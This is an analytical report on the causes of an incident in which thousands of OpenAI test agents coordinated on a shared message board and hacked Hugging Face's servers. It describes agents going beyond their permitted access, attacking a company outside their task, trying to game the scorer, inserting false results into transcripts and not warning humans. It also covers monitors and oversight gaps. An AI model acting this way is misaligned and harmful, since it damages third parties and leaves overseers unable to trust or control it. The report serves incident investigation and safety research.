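Among the participants, the strongest candidate for a but-for cause is the agent that found both the credentials and the first weakness. Hundreds of others were looking for the same thing and might have found the weakness later. But many of the agents, including all eleven that the investigators' AI tools classed as the main organisers, stopped about 21 hours after the discovery. If finding the weakness had taken another day, few agents might have been left to use it. To test this, researchers would have to rerun the attack without that one agent and measure how long the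 others took to find the weakness.

The organisers' sudden stop is also the closest thing to an experiment on their influence. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply afterwards, but ordinary participants had stopped too, and the attack had turned up little about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, so the drop doesn't show whether the remaining agents needed leaders.

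The agents' silence is another possible cause. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. If one warning would have made OpenAI stop the test, each of the hundreds of agents that knew of the attack and stayed silent was a but-for cause by omission. But some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A warning also might not have been enough, since on 27 June staff had learned of an earlier message board and let that test continue.

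### Impossible tasks and a mistaken assumption

Wijk and colleagues report that the agents which began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The board in May also began with a task that an agent couldn't complete, because the agent had no access to a file. This is good evidence that impossible tasks encourage such behaviour, but it doesn't show that the attack depended on them.

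Suppose that 35% of the agents had impossible tasks and that these agents made up 80% of the 1,200 on the board. The 80% is invented, because the report gives no such count. An agent with an impossible task would then have been about 7.4 times as likely to join the board as one with a solvable task. If nothing else explains the difference, the probability that an agent on the board with an impossible task would otherwise have stayed away is

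PN = 1 − 1/7.4 ≈ 0.87

But if every task had been solvable, about 370 agents would still have joined at the lower rate. The main board had only 53 agents posting three hours after its first message, so 370 might well have been enough to start an attack. However, agents with solvable tasks would have had less reason to keep looking for ways to deceive the scorer. An investigator therefore needs both the actual counts and reruns with solvable tasks.

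The mistaken assumption about the scorer may also have been a but-for cause. An AI tool classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. Telling the agents that nobody would check how they got their answers might have averted the attack, because they would then have submitted the answers and passed by cheating. But this small change would be a bad repair, because it would leave OpenAI with false test results and no warning.

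### The channel they shared

The repository let the agents exchange messages and reach the internet, so removing it would probably have prevented the attack. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. If the same is true of the attack, separating the agents would have prevented it even with the route to the internet left open, and the cause would lie in how the system was arranged.

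Events in early July support this answer. On 6 July, OpenAI installed an empty repository, erasing the old messages, and closed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents had a new board within a day of the restart. Deleting the board was not a preventing change, because agents could still use the repository to communicate.

The harm condition also matters here. In May, agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's site but did nothing like the later attack. Separating the agents might have prevented the compromise of the production servers but not every misuse of someone else's credentials.

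### What OpenAI's staff could have changed

OpenAI says that on or around 26 May, about a month before the 27 June alert, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching parts of the internet it was not allowed to. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

Stopping the test on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack by itself, because the attack came from tests that began after staff took the repository offline on 5 July. To prevent it, staff would have had to delay the new tests until agents could no longer communicate through the repository. The decision to restart on 7 July is therefore a better candidate for a but-for cause than the decision to let the June test continue. However, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or its significance at the time.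 Warning them earlier might have changed the decision to restart.

OpenAI could also have stopped the attack after it began. The agents ran without the filters that block hacking in OpenAI's released products, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but OpenAI's terms excluded that question. A monitor that alerted staff without blocking anything would not have affected the measurement. Staff would have had time to act, since about 65 hours passed between the founding of the main board and the first command on a Hugging Face server.

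### OpenAI's explanation and its remedies

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers the breach as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued aims that their developers did not want) as of security (the barriers around them did not hold). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to the research model. OpenAI had trained that model to persist and to work with other agents, and part of the training took place while the earlier message board existed.

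This points to a cause that removing agents one by one cannot reveal. If training taught the model to look for other agents' messages, every copy had the same tendency, and a rerun without the founder would still include about a thousand agents that could take its place. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the tendency was not unique to the research model.

OpenAI and the outside report differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions and other material relevant to their tasks. An AI tool that Wijk and colleagues used classified the main motive as learning about the scorer for about 60 of the 100 agents, and as getting solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The difference affects which fix to choose, because hiding the solutions would do little to discourage an agent that wanted to learn about the scorer. The investigators didn't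 have time to check these classifications, and they note that agents may have wanted other agents' records either to find solutions or to learn about the scorer.

OpenAI groups its remedies under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It has removed the repository from the research environment, and it plans to monitor the agents' reasoning and centralise its response to incidents. Making several changes at once is sensible for safety because any one of them might fail, but if no further attack occurs, nobody will know which change prevented it.

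According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta later reported that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. So similar incidents don't require OpenAI's research model or its repository, although this attack may have depended on both.

### Why the investigation could not settle the question

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything that Wijk and colleagues read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the board's beginnings in May, the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour arose in training, and how well the safeguards worked. In the discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation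 of agents' behavior*, one reader objected that the team was too small and the scope far too narrow.

The records were also incomplete and partly falsified. The agents had inserted false results into at least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would be harder to detect. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Where they could check their estimates, the median error was 12 seconds, but a few were wrong by hours. Such errors matter when investigators need to tell whether one agent copied another or had the same idea independently.

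Anyone on the board could post under any name. Some agents began signing messages on 13 July, but only 429 messages had been signed by the end of that day, compared with more than 70,000 messages and files in total. The investigators identified who wrote messages by tracing them back to the transcripts. A record of signed messages would have made this easier.

Access to more data changed their conclusions. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They then thought the name used by the founder and the coordinator referred to a project phase. They learned only on their third visit that it referred to agents, so a report based on the earlier data could have missed both suspects.

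Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the AI agents had lied but aren't confident that they would have noticed a lie. The attackers' reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because what a model writes doesn't always match what determines its actions.

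Most importantly, the investigators couldn't run the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. Because OpenAI kept the research model in restricted storage, a later investigation could still run it if OpenAI agreed.

Reruns would be expensive because each would involve tens of thousands of agents for several days. Suppose researchers repeated the test three times unchanged and three times with a separate repository for each agent, and only the unchanged runs led to an attack. If separating the agents made no difference and exactly three of the six runs led to an attack, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that those were the three unchanged runs. Smaller runs would cost less, but they might not produce an attack even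 without any change, because fewer agents would be searching for messages and weaknesses.

### What a better inquiry would need

METR had proposed a more thorough investigation before this one began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR also wants them to search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour and test the effect of removing parts of that data.

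To test the influence of the earlier board, OpenAI could train one version of the research model on all the original data and another without the runs in which agents used the board. It could then give both versions the same tasks and count how often their agents started a board. If the second version did so much less often, that would be strong evidence that training had taught the behaviour. OpenAI would need to train each version several times, because results vary between training runs. It would also have to remove examples in which agents learned to cooperate in other ways, or the second version might learn the same habit from those.

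Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the records that an inquiry needs. They divide causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers build and train an agent. Here, they include training for persistence.
- **Contextual factors** come from the task, the tools and the information an agent receives. They include the impossible tasks and the shared repository.
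- **Cognitive errors** are mistakes in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They include the false assumption about the scorer and the decision to attack a company outside the task.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain because the other factors give rise to them. This helps to explain why correcting one agent's decision might achieve little when the others had the same training and the same kind of task. The scheme describes one agent and its surroundings, so an investigator would have to treat messages from the other 1,200 agents as part of each agent's context. She would still need a causal model that connects the agents to find out which events depended on which.

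The next table compares what METR and Ezell and colleagues ask for with what the investigators had.

| Evidence | Who asks for it | Available in August 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts, including reasoning | both | mostly |
| Time of each action | Ezell and colleagues | no, the investigators estimated it |
| Interviews with staff | METR | yes, with about nine researchers |
| Access to the models involved | both | only to GPT-5.6 Sol |
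| Search of the training data | METR | no |
| Retraining without some of the data | METR | no |

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete activity logs by default for an initial period, and for longer when agents do risky work. They also recommend keeping a history of changes to the system and records of each tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it. In this case, those records would include the contents of the repository before OpenAI replaced it on 6 July. OpenAI says it preserved the old repository's storage, but the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.

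These records describe the agents and their tools, but not the decisions of the people in charge. To judge whether the restart on 7 July was a but-for cause, investigators would need to know who had heard of the message board by then, what they told the people who approved the restart, and whether anyone proposed waiting. To find out, they would need to read internal messages and interview the staff who handled the June and July alerts.
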